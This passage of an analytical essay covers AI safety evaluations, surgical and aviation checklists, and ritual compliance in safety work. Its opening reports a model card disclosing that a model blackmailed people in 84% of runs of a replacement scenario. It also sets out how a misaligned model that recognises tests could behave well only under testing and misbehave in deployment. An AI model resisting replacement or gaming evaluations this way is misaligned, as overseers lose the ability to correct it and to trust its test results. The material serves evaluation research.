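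Staff who had worked on the card disputed parts of this. They said that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests, and that when training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, they gave more weight to others. They had also tested earlier models and early versions of this one, and thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. They said they had not meant the alignment assessment as proof of safety, since their case for release rested on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. The point about early versions seems the most useful, because it cites evidence that would have looked different if the model had been deceptive. The card also included unfavourable results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the card disclosed that the model resorted to blackmail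 84% of the time in a scenario where another model was about to replace it.

Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much the evidence from a test depends on whether the model can recognise it as a test. In their example, a coding assistant must pass 1,000 tests before people use it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned and prefers to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time in both tests and real use, passing all 1,000 tests cuts the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can always tell a test from real use, it can write secure code in every test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay even.

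If the assistant can't tell the two apart, and it acts so as to get as much insecure code as possible into real use, its best rate of misbehaviour is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test. Partial recognition gives odder results. When real use often contains some unmistakable sign that it is real, the assistant may do best to behave well until it sees one, and in that case adding more tests does not help at all. (Nothing here requires a model to have desires, only to behave as if it were planning.)

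### When nobody knows the rates

The worked example assumed that 30% of dangerous models pass. For a real evaluation, someone would have to measure that rate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that current methods give unreliable assessments of both models' capabilities and their tendencies. The direct way to measure it is to run the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test catches them. Prompts also tend to come in families that share a template, so a test has fewer independent trials than prompts. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts give only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

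There is reason to think that dangerous models often pass. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list the assumptions needed to treat a low score as evidence of safety: evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and the elicitation was good enough. If any of these is false, a larger share of dangerous models will pass. They would still run evaluations when nobody can justify these assumptions, but would not let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe.

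A rough estimate of the share of dangerous models that pass is sometimes enough. In the worked example, a pass justifies release as long as that share is below about 85%, so a developer who could only place it between 20% and 60% would still know that a pass justifies release. But real priors and payoffs are at least as uncertain, and people who represent them with imprecise probabilities lose some of the theory's guarantees. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem does not extend to these people, at least under the plausible decision theories for such cases.

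### Value outside the release decision

A test that is useless for one decision may still inform another. A hospital choosing whether to buy access to a model has different costs and alternatives from the developer, so a result that could never have changed the developer's decision might change the hospital's. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations help researchers understand how capabilities develop, give early warning of effects on jobs, and provide shared facts for arguments about regulation. These benefits mostly require a result that depends on something real about the model, so they are better reasons to run a test whose result the developer ignores than to run one that every model passes.

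Tests can also limit harm through deterrence, even when they fail to catch a misaligned model. In the example from Kovařík and colleagues, a misaligned assistant that can't recognise tests but still passes them causes about ten security flaws in 10,000 uses, instead of one in every use. People may respond similarly, since engineers who expect a rigorous test have more reason to fix problems beforehand. But the effect depends on the chance of getting caught, so a test that passes everything can deter only those who don't know that it does.

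## How checklists in surgery and aviation become routine ticking

For most AI evaluations, nobody has measured how often a dangerous model would pass. Safety checks in surgery are easier to study because a researcher can watch a team in the operating room and compare what it does with the later record. Researchers have done this in several countries, and others have measured whether the checks improve patient outcomes.

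### What the surgical checklist is for

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists all the items.

At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation she has agreed to and its site on her body. They also check her allergies, her airway, the risk of heavy bleeding and the blood-oxygen monitor. At the "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure again. The surgeon describes any critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist and the nurses raise their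 own concerns, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics she needs within the past hour. At the "sign out", before she leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needles, sponges and instruments are accounted for and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses her recovery.

Some of these items are reminders with a definite answer, such as the one about antibiotics, and others are prompts for a conversation. In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) attribute most surgical errors to failures of communication, leadership and teamwork. Much of the benefit ought therefore to come from these conversations, and the rest of the team learns nothing if a nurse ticks the boxes silently.

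### Studies that disagree about whether it works

Haynes and colleagues recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and Canada. They then followed another 3,955 patients after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Major complications and deaths fell sharply.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared patient outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before the checklist was introduced with those in the three months after, and found almost no change. Yet nearly all the large community hospitals had reported using it in 99% to 100% of operations, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015).

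Neither study had a control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in Norway in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order.

| Study | Size | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 7,688 patients, 8 hospitals | 11.0% and 7.0% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
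| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,741 procedures, 101 hospitals | 3.86% and 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% and 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 4,475 procedures, 2 hospitals | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% (not significant) |

*The Norwegian "after" figures cover only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. The studies defined complications differently.*

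Urbach's team and Lucian Leape, who wrote the accompanying editorial, suspected that many surgical teams in Ontario had not carried out the checklist properly. Biffl and colleagues think it just as likely that the successful studies were misleading. People often work more carefully when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues still found a significant improvement after allowing for whether an observer was in the room. But the unobserved teams filled in the study's data sheets themselves, so they almost certainly remained aware of the study. Ontario also had less room to improve, since its complication rate started at about a third of the rate in the eight hospitals.

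The results for individual hospitals suggest that, if the checklist worked, it worked in more than one way. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Reminders could produce those improvements without any team discussion. At one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though the share of patients who received all six measured safety steps stayed at 94%. Team briefings may explain that fall, but the researchers couldn't measure how faithfully teams held them, and chance or the Hawthorne effect could also be responsible.

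The Norwegian trial is better evidence of a real effect, though the 11.5% complication rate in the table probably overstates the checklist's benefit. A Dutch study that Biffl and colleagues describe found that teams completed the checklist less often for urgent cases and sicker patients, who tend to do worse anyway. Even when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the changeover, including those where the team skipped some or all of the checklist, complications fell to 12.4%.

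De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of the surgical checklist. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18. One of those four was a randomised trial of 700 patients in India, where 5.7% died with the checklist and 10% without it. Most of the other studies had weak designs. The checklist probably prevents some complications, at least where teams carry it out, but the evidence that it prevents deaths is much less consistent.

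### What observers saw

*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) draws on 112 hours of observation at two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, and on interviews with 39 staff. It distinguishes use of the checklist from completeness (covering every item) and fidelity (ticking an item only after the team has actually made the check at the right time).

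In the British hospitals, staff used the checklist in every operation the researchers saw, and they filled in every form, but they followed the steps as intended less consistently. Teams often did the sign in together with the time out, when the patient was already unconscious and couldn't confirm anything. During one set of checks, a scrub nurse and a student stood at their trolley, talking and preparing equipment, and answered when someone called on them.

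At the African hospital, a nurse usually filled in the form alone. The teams never introduced themselves, but the nurse always ticked the box for introductions. The hospital had no surgical marker pens, yet every form recorded the site as marked. Once, a nurse recorded a specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

The scrub nurse in Britain performed her checks by rote, without much attention. The nurse in Africa falsely recorded checks that nobody had made. Only rote performance can amount to ritual compliance, but outsiders can easily confuse it with false recording because both leave a completed form.

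To measure what surgical teams leave out, Biffl and colleagues had operating-room staff who were not involved in the operation secretly record which checklist items the team covered. They recorded 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals. In an earlier survey, over 90% of the Colorado hospitals that responded had said they used the checklist.

| What the team did before the first cut | Share of operations |
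|---|---|
| Confirmed the patient and procedure | 95–99% |
| Stopped all other activity | 77% |
| Discussed the anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Introduced themselves | 30% |
| Discussed expected blood loss | 19% |
| Discussed how long the operation would take | 16% |

Items with a definite answer were completed far more often than most of the discussion prompts. In 9% of the observers' reports, most of the team was not paying attention, and in 4% the team was "just going through the motions". Skipping items therefore seems much more common than performing them by rote, but an observer who hears someone mention blood loss can't tell whether anyone takes it in.

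Staff may follow a checklist more closely when they know they are being watched. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), two observers in Basel operating rooms saw teams cover nearly every item in 72 time outs. But in the sign outs they watched, teams failed to carry out the procedure correctly in 25 of 32 operations, mostly because someone essential had left or was busy. At the African hospital, staff went from using the checklist in a few operations to using it in all of them by the last two days of the researchers' visit, but they did not fill in the forms any more completely.

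Two studies bear on whether Ontario's teams were really doing what their hospitals reported. In 2011, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. (The researchers had invited 913 people, so those who agreed may have had more to complain about.)

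Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Ontario hospital between 2017 and 2019 for *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*. They found that nurses often ticked every box in advance. One nurse completed the form while her colleagues were still putting the patient to sleep. Teams rarely held the debrief at the end, and nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", but the debrief boxes were always filled in. Baxter also worked on the study by Urbach's team.

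Facey and colleagues studied one hospital several years after the checklist was introduced, so their findings can't establish what happened across the province. Together with the 2011 interviews, however, the findings make it hard to trust a rate of 99%. They don't show that patients would have done better if the teams had carried out every step.

### How ticking outlasts checking

Anyone who makes the same check thousands of times and always gets the same answer may stop looking properly. For many cockpit checks, one pilot reads out an item and another looks at the control and replies with its setting. For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a report for NASA, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener interviewed airline pilots. Many said that they had looked at a control in the wrong position, "seen" it in the right one and replied accordingly. For example, a pilot checking the flaps, the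 movable panels that give a wing extra lift for take-off, might look at a lever set to zero and answer "five" because it had been at five every other time he checked. In 1988 a Delta airliner crashed on take-off from Dallas/Fort Worth with its flaps up, killing 14 people, after the first officer had given the normal answer to the flap item on the checklist.

A pilot can perform a check as written and believe his answer but still be wrong, so nobody could find the error by asking him whether he had really looked.

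There is less evidence for habituation in surgery, because none of these observers followed the same teams for years to see whether their attention faded. One study in the review by de Jager and colleagues suggests that some benefits may last. The share of high-risk patients who had to return to the operating room because of an infection fell from 3.0% before the checklist to 1.6% straight afterwards, and was 1.6% a year later and 1.7% after two years. The fall was only just statistically significant. Preventing infections depends partly on giving antibiotics on time, and a nurse's reminder still prompts the team to give them even if the nurse does it out of habit.

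A second cause is that hospitals often separate recording the checklist from carrying it out. At the Ontario hospital, the surgeon generally led the checklist, while a nurse recorded it on a computer form in the patient's record. To confirm the debrief on time, the nurse had to return to the form at the end of the operation, when people were leaving and the next patient was due. If she missed a box, an error notice could arrive three weeks later. It went to whoever had finished the record, even if that nurse had not been in the room for the step. The form had a "no" option, but most nurses did not consider it realistic, and some thought they had to answer "yes" to close the record.

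*How does the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist fit* (Wæhle, Haugen and colleagues, 2020) reports on a return in 2016 to two surgical units from the Norwegian trial. At one hospital, a nurse had to tick a separate box for each of the checklist's three parts. At the other, a single tick after the sign in or the time out recorded the whole checklist as performed, including parts that were still to come. The hospital with the single box reported higher compliance. The hospitals differed in other ways, but the reported rates may have depended more on the design of the forms than on what the teams did.

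Many items also don't fit the case at hand. Expected blood loss matters in major surgery but can seem absurd in a routine hernia repair, and people who have worked together for years feel silly introducing themselves. One British anaesthetist refused to give his name, saying, "I think we all know each other by now". In Norway, anaesthetists saw little point in the sign in because they had already assessed the patient and tested their equipment under older routines. Staff who meet irrelevant items every day may learn to treat the whole list as a formality, including the items that matter.

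Adapting the checklist to local conditions, the obvious remedy, can remove the part that makes it useful. Most of the people Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed said their hospitals had changed the list considerably, often to suit existing routines. Some changes meant that the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses no longer had to talk to each other at the key moments. The number of items covered is also an imperfect guide to how well a team is talking. In Colorado, general surgeons skipped more items than orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons did, but observers rated the general surgeons as more active participants.

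Rank makes routine ticking harder to correct. Nurses usually had to start or record the checklist, but they had little power over the surgeons who had to take part. A nurse in Ontario said that if she went back to ask whether a surgeon had done a step, the answer would be "of course we did". Facey and colleagues saw no operation in which the surgeon stopped to make sure the nurse could keep track. At the African hospital, nurses feared for their careers if they challenged a surgeon. A Norwegian nurse sometimes told surgeons who mumbled through the list to repeat it louder, but she said this took years of experience. The checklist seems to work best where junior staff can already speak up, although it is partly meant to get them to do so.

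Finally, hospitals and governments turn the compliance rate into a target. The Ontario hospital aimed for 100% complete records, and the province considered its reported checklist use when making funding decisions. Nobody audited the figures. Managers visited nurses who left a box empty, but nurses faced no consequences for a false tick. Once nurses tick the debrief box whether or not the team has held a debrief, the tick is no evidence that one took place.

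Facey and colleagues call this arrangement a moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking risks whose consequences fall on others. The term fits the surgeons better than the nurses, because surgeons could skip the debrief without penalty, while the nurse who signed for it risked a charge of professional misconduct. Any harm from a missed problem would fall on the patient.

Targets are only part of the explanation. The British hospitals also audited checklist use and could discipline staff who refused, and observers there saw teams go through the list aloud in every operation. One staff member cited the rule when telling reluctant surgeons that they had to stop and do it. Monitoring can apparently get people to perform a procedure, at least where junior staff can count on support. It did much less to ensure that they performed it properly, because the audits generally didn't record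 how teams used the checklist. Biffl and colleagues report a similar gap in another British study, covering 294 operations at five hospitals. Official audits put checklist use at 95%, but observers saw active participation in 73% of cases and heard teams share all the information in only 55%.

### When rote execution is the aim

Some steps ought to be automatic. Everyone in an operating room knows that patients often need antibiotics before the first cut, but people still forget. At the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, staff gave antibiotics correctly to 56% of patients before the checklist was introduced and to 83% afterwards, without needing to learn anything new about infection. A fixed routine also keeps the step from depending on who is on duty or how tired they are.

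Rote execution works best when the step is simple, the right answer is known in advance and someone can easily check the answer, as with counting sponges in surgery. British teams often rushed the sign out, but Aveling and colleagues found that their equipment counts were extremely thorough. A bored nurse who counts 19 sponges when there should be 20 will still notice that one is missing, because she has to compare her count with the expected number. A glance at a flap lever gives less protection, because the pilot can give the expected answer without taking in the lever's position.

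Routines are most useful when people are in a hurry, but that is also when people are most likely to skip them. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, reports that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. A strong habit might have helped there more than asking staff to think about the purpose of each item.

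Even the conversational items can benefit from habit. Biffl and colleagues defend discussing every item, including in routine cases, because it gets everyone on the team used to speaking up. Introductions may be tedious in routine cases and still make it easier for a junior nurse to interrupt when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although none of these studies tested it directly. It would depend on the team actually talking, since a nurse who fills in the form alone doesn't get used to speaking up.

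### Sponge counts and conversations in AI evaluation

No study here involved AI evaluators, so the comparison with their work has to be by analogy. Several steps in testing a model are much like a sponge count:

- confirming that the version under test is the one the company plans to release
- checking that every task ran and that none crashed
- matching the number of attempts to the test's instructions
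- recording whether the safety filters were on or off

A tired engineer can do these checks from a list, and it would be foolish to rely on her memory or judgement instead. Two of OpenAI's problems with GPT-6 Astra look like errors that a checklist might have caught earlier: the misconfigured health test and the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. The browser check would work better if the engineer had to copy down the version number and compare it with the public one, because she could tick a box marked "correct version" without looking, as happened with the flap lever.

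Other evaluation steps resemble the surgical team's discussion before the first cut. Staff have to ask whether a low score means the model lacks a skill or the testers didn't try hard enough, and whether a high score reflects skill or memorization. Someone should ask the biologist what worries her that the test doesn't cover. A list could have reminded someone at OpenAI to look at how Astra got its perfect hacking score, but no list of expected answers could have told staff to doubt that score.

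Elicitation falls partly into each group. An engineer can count the hours spent, the attempts allowed and the tools provided, and check them against a minimum. But people who know the model and people who know the field have to argue over whether that effort was enough to bring out what a determined attacker would find. If a form reduces that argument to a box marked "elicitation adequate", the engineer who fills it in is in much the same position as the nurse with the debrief box, particularly if the engineer reports to the people who want to launch.

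## Safety work done to show that safety is being managed

A form with a box marked "elicitation adequate" may not help the engineer who fills it in, but her employer can show it to customers and regulators, who can't watch her work. The need to satisfy outsiders largely explains why organisations keep procedures that do not reduce risk and add more of them.

### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

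The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society regards them as the proper way to run a school, a hospital or a firm, whereas scholars had usually assumed that their purpose was to coordinate work. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings in money and wards off criticism whether or not they help with the work. In one of their examples, a firm's econometric analysis helps to justify its plans to investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes it.

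Official procedures often get in the way of the job, so organisations let daily work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep the formal structure in place but let staff work as they see fit. They also avoid inspecting the work too closely, because an inspection might expose the gap between procedure and practice. People can do all this in good faith, trusting that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

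Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two such gaps. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but ignores it, or breaks it so often that it has no effect. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but this does little to achieve the rule's purpose. The Ontario hospital where nurses ticked the debrief box without holding a debrief is an example of policy-practice decoupling. If its teams had held every debrief but never learned anything from one, it would have been an example of means-ends decoupling.

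Ritual compliance is means-ends decoupling in a procedure that changes something's official status. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders were demanding more accountability. Monitoring makes a rule harder to ignore, but it can't make a useless rule work. It can even make matters worse, because staff then spend time following a useless rule they would otherwise have ignored. Legislators who require an AI developer to comply with its own safety framework, as California's have, are therefore addressing policy-practice decoupling, but not whether the tests in the framework are any good.

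### Safety work and the safety of work

In research on accident prevention, *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) uses "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment. The "safety of work" is the actual prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance. They accept that it may prevent injuries, but say its purpose is also to convince people inside and outside the organisation that the organisation is doing enough.

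The performance matters so much because the safety of work is extremely hard to demonstrate. Suppose a company has a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident each year, and a new procedure might halve it. Even a century without a fatal accident would be only weak evidence that the procedure worked, because the chance of such a century is 61% if the procedure works and 37% if it does nothing. But the company can show within a month that it has trained all its staff in the procedure. As Rae and Provan put it, evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of the safety of work.

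Their model divides safety work into four kinds.

| Kind of safety work | What it does | Example from industry | Possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Expresses a shared commitment to safety | Opening a meeting with a story about an accident | An executive's talk to staff about catastrophic risk |
| Demonstrated | Shows outsiders that the organisation manages safety | Preparing for a certification visit | Publishing a system card |
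| Administrative | Sets internal rules and carries them out | Filling in a risk assessment | Filling in a release template |
| Physical | Changes the work or the equipment to remove a danger | Fitting a guard to a machine | Retraining a model that helps with dangerous requests |

*The AI examples are an analogy and do not come from Rae and Provan.*

An evaluation can belong to more than one of these kinds. It can't make a model safer by itself, but it reduces risk when it leads someone to change the model, strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, as SecureBio's DNA-screening test apparently did for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a test could never lead to such a change, publishing its results is little more than demonstrated safety work.

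In a companion study, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing in the field. The professionals often could not state the objective behind their tasks, which were mostly social, demonstrated and administrative. The researchers report an absence of work directed at reducing risks to workers, and they found that line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice.

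The sample of twelve people is small. The researchers also sorted the tasks into categories that two of them had already devised, so the study does not test whether those categories are the right ones. A person who can't state an objective may still be doing something useful, just as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how she knows. Engineers or line managers may have been doing the physical safety work, but it is still striking that safety specialists contributed so little to it directly.

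Useless safety work also tends to accumulate. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, uses the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that accumulate in the name of safety but may not contribute to it. Managers can add a procedure after an accident to show that the organisation has responded. Removing one saves people some time, but the manager risks being blamed for the next accident even if the procedure was useless, because that is very hard to prove. Provan adds that clutter can increase risk by worsening people's attitudes to safety.

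### Unwarranted confidence and the Nimrod aircraft

Safety work done partly to convince people may convince them of something false. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance of safety. They see it in daily safety work as well as in the history of accidents. The name refers to probative value, meaning how far a result should move a reasonable person's belief. Probative blindness occurs when an activity reveals little about whether the system is safe but people feel reassured by it anyway. The term does not apply to staff who know that a test is weak and discount its results.

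The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006 shows how this can happen. The Nimrod entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. A duct near the bottom of its fuselage carried air at around 400 degrees through a bay next to a fuel tank. In about 1979 the manufacturer added an extra air-conditioning unit that used the hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. During refuelling, fuel could now overflow from a valve just in front of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

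New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Work on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

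On 2 September 2006, soon after Nimrod XV230 had refuelled over Afghanistan, fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve and that a hot duct had ignited it. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, compares the safety case with the real aircraft.

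| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for the air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
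| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight |

These errors probably made the safety case worse than having none. Without a safety case, someone worried about a fire in the bay might have investigated, but anyone who consulted this one would have read that an extinguishing system was already in place.

The sign-off was also careless. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the danger of a fire from the duct. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The team later classed the risk of fire from the duct as "tolerable". A duct had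 burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The Nimrod Review concluded that the safety case process was fatally undermined by an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as a record of something they already know, and will conclude that the aircraft is safe whether or not it is. The 30 years deserved some weight, but the aircraft had lacked the extra air conditioning for the first ten and the permanent refuelling equipment for the first twenty. The RAF had also been flying it more intensively since the late 1990s, as it aged.

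The usual format of a safety case can encourage the same mistake. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned that such diagrams can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections to safety cases, but they take seriously the objection that people who write safety cases look mainly for evidence that supports the conclusion.

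The people most likely to spot the errors never saw the safety case. Aircrew could have explained when the duct was in use, and ground crew could have described how often the couplings leaked. But few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed, and the full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site. The project team relied on BAE's work and QinetiQ had not read it, but both signed, which gave the false impression that three organisations had checked the safety case.

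The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect example of ritual compliance, because people did not carry out the procedure faithfully. BAE cut corners, the project team failed to follow its own safety management plan, and QinetiQ broke the relevant regulations when it signed off. Some people at BAE knew how much work remained. The probative blindness was among the people who accepted the handover and were, in Haddon-Cave's words, "lulled into a false sense of security".

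Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE's response that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Enemy presence did cut short the crash scene investigation, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the safety case would have been wrong about the fire suppression system even if XV230 had landed safely.

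A better objection is that one accident can't show how common the problem is. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) warn in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that accidents are rare and complex enough to support too many interpretations. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were far too long, sometimes so that consultants could justify their invoices, and some were written by secretaries at consulting firms. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard much the same about railway safety cases. So the Nimrod safety case was probably not exceptional, though nobody knows how many equally careless safety cases describe systems that never fail.

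### What studies of AI teams have found

People in AI have worried about box-ticking since at least the first ethics checklists. Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Fairness work then depended largely on individuals acting on their own initiative. The practitioners thought a checklist could support those people and turn improvised efforts into a regular process, but they also feared colleagues would just tick the boxes.

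Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, transparency, privacy or safety of AI systems in companies, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Since about 2023, studies have increasingly found specialist jobs, internal audits and compulsory checklists where there had once been only volunteers. Some practitioners now adapt fairness checklists to their own projects and build them into their usual tools, which teams rarely did when Madaio and colleagues designed their checklist.

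Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners with too little time say that documentation has become just a compliance task and that fairness evaluations have become performative. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Balayn in which many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to defend the model. This comes close to ritual compliance, and anyone who tries enough metrics will probably find one that makes the model look good.

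Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and reviews could turn into "symbolic compliance", which they define as formally adopting structures, documents or reviews that satisfy regulators "without materially altering underlying practices or risk outcomes". The definition covers both of Bromley and Powell's gaps, policy-practice decoupling (practices don't change) and means-ends decoupling (practices change but risks don't). The warning draws on legal scholarship about other fields. Lauren Edelman showed that American employers responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by building up personnel procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. For AI, Deng and colleagues say only that such dynamics "may already be emerging".

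Their caution seems right, because most of the evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work, using contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. In surgery, the extent to which practice differed from the records became clear only when observers were in the operating room. Practitioners who complain of box-ticking may be describing it accurately, but researchers can't tell from interviews how often it happens or how much risk it leaves in place.

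*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study done from inside a company, describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI startup in November 2025. Eight staff, most of them developers, considered 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act. In small groups, they noted what they already did about each requirement and proposed ways to meet it. The whole group then placed each proposal on a chart of effort against impact.

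The developers welcomed the requirement to keep automatic logs. They already wanted better records of what their system did, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and a single new tool would meet both needs. A quick check was enough to confirm that the product already met the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. But the staff put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the "Money Pit" corner of the chart, which meant high effort and low impact. They rated the documentation's value apart from compliance as "negligible". They already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and they thought the formal process would help auditors more than it would inform their own work.

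Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement when they can see that it helps users or improves the product, and treat it superficially when it seems to serve only outside verification. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on eight people at one small company, and Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer. The chart also records opinions about impact rather than measured impact. Legal uncertainty may have lowered some of the ratings. The company built on other firms' models, so its staff struggled to work out what the data rules required, and the EU had not yet published a promised template for simplifying the documentation.

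All these studies concern AI teams in industry, not tests for dangerous capabilities at the frontier developers, so their findings may not apply to those tests. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older kinds of machine learning, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator who specialises in biological weapons probably understands her tests better than a product developer understands a fairness metric. But a catastrophe from a frontier model would be rare, so a developer can hardly measure whether its tests prevent one. Rae and Provan's argument suggests that evidence of testing will then tend to be used in place of evidence of safety.

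### The case for demonstrating safety to others

Safety work done for outsiders can be useful. People exposed to a risk have good reason to ask what a company has done about it, and they can't find out unless someone writes it down. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight of self-interested organisations requires evidence. The startup's developers may have seen little value in documentation because they already knew what it would contain, but a regulator investigating an accident would not have that knowledge.

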